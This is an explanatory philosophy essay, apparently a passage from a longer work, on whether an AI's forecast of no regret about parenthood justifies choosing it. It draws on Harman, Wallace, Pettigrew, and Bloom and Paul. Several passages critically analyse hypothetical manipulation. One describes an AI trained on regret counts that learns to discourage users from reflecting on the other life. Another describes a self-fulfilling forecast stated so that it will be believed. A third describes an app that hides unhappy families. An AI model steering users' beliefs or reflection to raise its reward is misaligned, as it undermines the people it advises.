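| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
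| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The columns show how raters judged answers during training. People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, but those who used the one trained on hindsight ratings felt far less regret. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

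The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product. If the television lacks 8K, the user who buys it won't get 8K, whatever the chatbot said. The user's requirement also stays fixed throughout, whereas a transformative choice may change what the person wants. To train an AI on hindsight about parenthood, developers would have to simulate whether Nadia will have regrets at 44, so they would first need an accurate forecast of her regret.

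If they had one, the training would still reward the AI for guiding people towards whichever option leaves them content, for whatever reason. Paul's lobotomy patients were content too. And if the simulated Nadia could remember the conversation, the AI could also be rewarded for persuading her not to look back. Suppose 20 of 100 users would have regrets. Helping them choose better would prevent 5, and discouraging them from thinking about the other life would prevent 10. An AI whose reward depended only on the number of regrets would learn to discourage users from thinking about the other life.

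Asking people again after the event avoids the need to simulate their hindsight. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, then asks again when something related happens, such as a booking confirmation arriving after a chat about travel. In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations with chatbots and gave second ratings for 71 of them. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the answer elsewhere. The trial was very small, and two weeks is too short to learn whether someone regrets a choice like having a child. The person looking back has also already heard what the AI said, a problem that simulated hindsight can avoid.

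### Can a self-fulfilling forecast be justified?

Suppose the invented table is right and the AI knows it. The AI tells Nadia that she has a 90% chance of no regret, expecting her to believe it. It has good evidence that such forecasts come true, which should satisfy an evidentialist, and its method is accurate, which should satisfy a reliabilist. A belief can be true partly because someone holds it. Expecting a talk to go well may help a nervous speaker speak better, and a coach who knows this can reasonably predict a good talk.

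But the AI would have had equally good evidence for a 70% forecast, because that would also have come true. It therefore can't choose between the two on the evidence. It might choose 90% because regret is unpleasant, but that is a reason to want Nadia to believe the forecast, not evidence that it is true.

People often make a prediction true by deciding something. Someone who decides to cook at eight, for example, can justifiably predict that dinner will be late. But an AI that made its forecast true this way would be deciding for Nadia how she will come to see her life. If she hasn't agreed to this, she has a complaint even if the forecast is accurate.

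Nadia may still not be justified in believing the forecast. She probably assumes that the 90% reflects facts about her and about parenthood, when ten points of it depend on her believing it. The AI could tell her, "About 80% of people like you have no regret if they never hear a forecast. Among those who hear a 90% forecast and believe it, 90% have no regret." If 90% of people who hear this explanation still have no regret, she can accept the figure knowing what it depends on. If the extra ten points disappear once people hear it, the forecast is accurate only for people who misunderstand it, and the AI cannot honestly explain its grounds without making it inaccurate.

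Even a forecast that survives this explanation can mislead her when she compares her options. Suppose that without a forecast, her chance of no regret is 80% if she has a child and 83% if she stays childless, and that a reassuring forecast would raise either by ten percentage points. If the AI includes this increase only in the figure for having a child, she will compare 90% with 83% and think that having a child carries less risk of regret. But staying childless has the slightly higher chance of no regret if the AI includes the increase in both figures (93% against 90%) or in neither (83% against 80%).

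## Does a justified forecast of no regret give a reason to choose?

Suppose the AI has tested its model on people like Nadia, and its forecast doesn't depend on her believing it. It tells her that if she has a child, there is a 90% chance she won't regret it in ten years. Whether it follows that she should have a child depends on why she wouldn't regret it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, not feeling happy. Being glad in this sense requires slightly more than having no regret, since someone who is indifferent between two lives has no regret but isn't glad.

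Similar reasoning can go badly wrong. A 14-year-old girl is considering conceiving a child. Having a child now would make it much harder for her to get a good education, and she would be a better mother if she waited. But she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now.

In Harman's other main case, parents can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear. If they decline it, deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had become someone quite different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, though she admits this is controversial.

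She doesn't think the later preferences are mistaken. The young mother may accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life she has with this child.

People's later gladness about a choice would give them a reason to make it if they should now prefer whatever they will reasonably prefer later, provided they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging by then. Harman calls this principle "Reflection for Desires" and rejects it. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If Nadia knows that tomorrow she will have good grounds for expecting rain on Sunday, she should expect it today, because both beliefs are about the same fact. But what it is reasonable to prefer can depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. The 14-year-old's later preference will be reasonable because of her love for her child, but she has no child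 to love yet.

The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so the same reasoning supports both options. Harman argues that this is only part of the problem. Waiting is so much better that the girl can go wrong, even though we tend to say that people who will be glad either way can't.

Choosing whichever option one would be *more* glad about wouldn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who barely has enough money to support her four children. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and couldn't bear the thought of it not existing. If she stopped at four, she would also be glad, but much less intensely.

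Harman thinks "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is often good, because what makes an option better usually also makes the person glad. Love for someone can undermine this reasoning, and so can being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Both would apply to many contented parents.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Nadia thinks parenthood and childlessness are equally likely to be the better life for her. If parenthood is better, her chance of not regretting a child is 95%. If it is worse, her chance is still 85%, because she would love the child. Overall, this gives the AI's 90%. If she somehow learned for certain that she would have no regret, the probability that parenthood is the better life would rise from 50% to only

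0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 53%

Harman's choice between working and seeing a film for the evening is different because people don't come to love an evening's work as they love a child. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she should work, and her chance of not regretting the work is 95% if working is better and 20% if the film is better. Learning that she would not regret working would then raise the probability that she should work to 83%.

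None of this makes having a child a bad choice for Nadia. The 14-year-old can see good reasons to wait, but Nadia may have none.

The argument is also compatible with Harman's later claim that Cecile can rationally have a child on a trusted adviser's word, as long as the adviser relies on more than the fact that parents are glad their children exist.

### Attachment to the life one has

In his book *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace offers an explanation of why people find it hard to regret such choices. Thomas Nagel, writing about the book in the London Review of Books, explains that, for Wallace, loving someone unconditionally commits a person to affirming whatever had to happen for the loved one to exist. Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic". It doesn't apply to everything people are glad about. A father can be glad that a firefighter rescued his children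 and still regret causing the fire, because he would much prefer that there had been no fire and no rescue.

Affirming a past choice doesn't justify it. In one of Wallace's examples, a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your plane, which then crashes. You can't regret missing the plane, but your friend should still have kept the promise. A parent may likewise be unable to regret a decision that was unjustified when they made it.

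Nagel thinks Wallace takes the idea too far. If someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp, the affirmation dynamic seems to commit everyone who loves that person to affirming the war that put them there. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The View from Here* objects that Wallace does surprisingly little to defend the affirmation dynamic.

Love also doesn't always prevent regret, as Ivanski and Donath found. Wallace could call some of the regretful parents they studied deeply ambivalent, his term for people with strong reasons for both affirmation and regret. His example is a version of the painter Gauguin, who abandoned his family to paint in the South Seas. Gauguin's work gives his life meaning, but his family still has a claim against him. Attachment only has to make regret less likely for a forecaster to use it, and it can do so even when the choice was poor.

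### Does predicted regret count for more?

The philosopher Dana Howard argues that predicted attitudes can help to justify a choice, but only if we consider the attitudes in every relevant possible future. Howard is mainly concerned with choices that transform other people. The deaf baby's parents, for example, can't justify declining the implant just by saying that he will be glad they did. They also have to consider how he would feel if he grew up hearing.

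On this view, the 90% forecast gives Nadia a reason to have a child only if her chance of not regretting childlessness is clearly below 90%. That difference would matter partly because regret is painful.

Harman considers the clearest possible case, in which a person would be glad if they acted and would regret it if they didn't. None of her examples shows that such a person could be wrong to act. But she leaves open whether an aversion could make it reasonable to regret choosing the better option, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of having chosen the worse one.

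Nadia could learn much more from a forecast of regret than from a forecast of no regret. With the invented numbers above, learning that she would regret having a child would lower the probability that parenthood is the better life from 50% to 25% (0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.10), while learning that she would not regret it would raise that probability only to 53%. Regret is stronger evidence because it would occur despite her love for the child.

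So even if predicting regret gives a good reason to avoid an option, predicting no regret needn't give an equally good reason to choose it. A high risk of regret would be a serious warning. Nadia learns from the 90% forecast mainly that she has no such warning, which may still matter a great deal if fear of regret is stopping her.

### Contentment with less

An adaptive preference is a preference a person forms because the alternatives are unavailable, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose an AI forecasts that Nadia won't regret having a child. She has the child, her partner does none of the childcare, and she gives up the job she likes. By 44 she has stopped wanting it back. She sincerely says she has no regret, so the forecast was right. But if she is content only because she expects less, her contentment is poor evidence that she has a good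 life.

Harman thinks a deaf adult can be glad to be deaf because he values the person he has become, without making any mistake about what he missed. It can be reasonable to prefer a trait that shaped one's character, whether or not life would have been better without it.

Other people can also produce contentment by changing someone's values. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. Paul and Sunstein worry that someone nudged into a transformative choice may approve of the nudge later only because it changed their values. Suppose an app steers Nadia towards parenthood by showing her only happy families. At 44 she may be grateful to it. If she would have been just as grateful to an app that steered her away from parenthood, her gratitude doesn't show that the steering was legitimate.

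We can't dismiss contentment just because the choice produced it, since every transformative choice changes what people value. It is more useful to ask whether the person would still be content if they knew how their contentment arose. For example, would Nadia still endorse her choice if she learned that the app had hidden every unhappy family from her?

Researchers could also ask parents, "Would you advise someone in the position you were in to have a child?" Parents' attachment to their own child has less influence on this answer than on whether they report regret. Wallace points out that someone can, without inconsistency, be glad to have been deaf and still want their own child to hear. A parent could similarly be glad to have had a child and still advise a friend against it. If 90% of parents like Nadia had no regret but only 60% would advise having a child, she should hear both figures.

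### Which values should Nadia choose by?

Even if nobody has manipulated her, the mother who has no regret will have different values from the woman who is choosing now. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that the difficulty is not just that values change, but that people can choose things they know will probably change them. Suppose Nadia's values, measured on a common scale, are as follows (the numbers are invented):

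| | Value of having a child | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia now | 4 | 6 |
| Nadia at 44, with a child | 9 | 3 |
| Nadia at 44, without a child | 2 | 7 |

Nadia wouldn't regret either choice, since each future Nadia prefers the life she has. The philosopher Isaacs holds that people should choose by their present values. If that is right, Nadia should stay childless, because she now values that life at 6 and parenthood at 4.

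Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) argues that prudence depends on how a person feels about a life while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. On this view, Nadia should compare the mother's 9 with the childless woman's 7, which makes having a child the prudent choice.

On this view, regret is irrelevant in itself. The mother has no regret because she values her own life at 9 and the childless life at only 3. If she valued the childless life at 10, she would wish she had stayed childless, but the comparison between 9 and 7 would still favour having a child.

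Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and takes a weighted average of how much each values the life that would result. Leaving out past selves, suppose Nadia gives her present self a weight of 0.6 and her future self 0.4:

having a child: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

staying childless: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4

Nadia should then stay childless. With the weights reversed, having a child scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6. Pettigrew thinks people may give more weight to selves who are more closely connected to their present self, for instance by sharing more of its memories and values. If motherhood would change Nadia's values more than staying childless would, she could give less weight to her future self as a mother than to her future childless self.

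Pettigrew, too, thinks that regret can point to the wrong option. He imagines a choice between two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. After the first pill, you would wish you had chocolate instead, but the first menu is clearly better.

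A forecast of regret can't supply the 9 and the 7 that both theories need. A count of regrets doesn't show how a contented mother's life compares with a contented childless woman's, because each parent judges her life by her own standards.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested considering people's preferences about their own preferences. A drug addict, for example, may want the drug but prefer not to want it. Nadia can ask whether she would like to become someone who prefers family life to freedom, and an AI could help by describing how parents' priorities usually change. But her answer may change too. She might be glad of the preferences she ends up with whether or not she becomes a mother, so she would still have to decide which self's answer counts.

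Agnes Callard, another philosopher, emphasises that people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose, which she calls aspiration. Someone may take a music class in order to love classical music, with only a dim sense of what there is to love. They act on a reason they expect to understand better later. If Nadia has a similar sense of what parents value, she can look after her niece more often and see whether that sense grows, although she can't have a child gradually. The forecast might encourage her by showing that people who try to become contented parents usually succeed, but it wouldn't give her a reason to try if nothing about parenthood attracted her.

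### Whose choice would it be?

*Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) begins with a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She yells, "For God's sake, this is serious!"

Bloom and Paul then imagine a benevolent AI that finds out which jobs similar people liked most, picks the best one for her and, for a small fee, declines the other. She would probably say afterwards that the AI had made her happier. But the choice would not be autonomous, because she didn't make it. It would also not be authentic, because for Bloom and Paul authenticity requires understanding what each life would be like. If the AI only gave her its figures and she decided for herself, her choice would be autonomous but still not authentic.

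Paul thinks autonomy alone is not enough. Suppose someone would rate their happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist. An AI that recommends dentistry might be replacing this person's preferences instead of satisfying them, and the new preferences would make the person glad of the change. Someone who relies only on the ratings can't tell which is happening, and might end up with a life that isn't based on anything they care about now.

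Bloom replies that people want a life with happiness, purpose and meaning, and that they have all they need to choose if they trust the data and make the final choice themselves. He agrees that an AI that considered only happiness would be inadequate, but he sees no reason why the data couldn't also cover meaning. He adds that people have to rank their options somehow, even if they do it by imagining each life.

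Paul's objection is a good reason for Nadia not to base her choice on the forecast alone. It is a weaker reason to ignore it, because if Paul is right that Nadia can't imagine parenthood, she can't make an authentic choice of this kind without the AI either.

In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen argues that people can instead choose by their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in wartime Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. Similarly, Nadia has reasons to have a child if she values family life and caring for others, and reasons not to if she values solitude and travel.

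One objection is that parenthood may change these values. McQueen replies that this needn't matter to someone who wants to act with integrity, since integrity means acting on what one cares about now. That seems right as an account of integrity, but the future still matters. If Nadia's present values were likely to lead her into decades of misery, she would have good reason to want to know.

Nadia values both family life and freedom, so her identity may not settle the question. McQueen suggests that people who are deeply torn can break the tie with something else, such as a love of new experiences or the knowledge that they usually make the best of things. A lower chance of regret for one option could also break the tie.

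McQueen also thinks parents should have reasons they could give to a partner or child. "I wanted to find out what it would be like" is not good enough as the main reason for having a child. "An AI gave me a 90% chance of not regretting you" would be little better. But the forecast could still calm Nadia's fears, and she could then have a child because she wants to raise one.

### Are people willing to let an AI decide?

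Psychological studies that Bloom and Paul cite found that people's willingness to rely on algorithms varies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were more accurate than human forecasters. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that this aversion depends on the task. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

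People also seem less willing to hand over serious decisions than small ones. Bloom and Paul report a study in which people were happy to toss a coin to choose between the opera and the theatre, but not to decide whose life to save. Bloom and Paul expect people to be similarly uncomfortable with letting an AI make a major life choice for them, but not with consulting one. Levitt's volunteers were a partial exception, since a coin toss influenced some of their important decisions.

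Bloom and Paul disagree about whether people also want to imagine the outcomes for themselves, and both say this needs more research. They point to a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people favoured intuition over deliberation when authenticity mattered. If that holds for parenthood, some people may resist basing the choice on calculation, whether they or an AI did it.

None of these studies tested whether people would follow a forecast of regret about having a child. Nadia might distrust such a forecast from the start, but she is unlikely to learn to distrust it by seeing it fail, because she would not know for ten years whether it was right.
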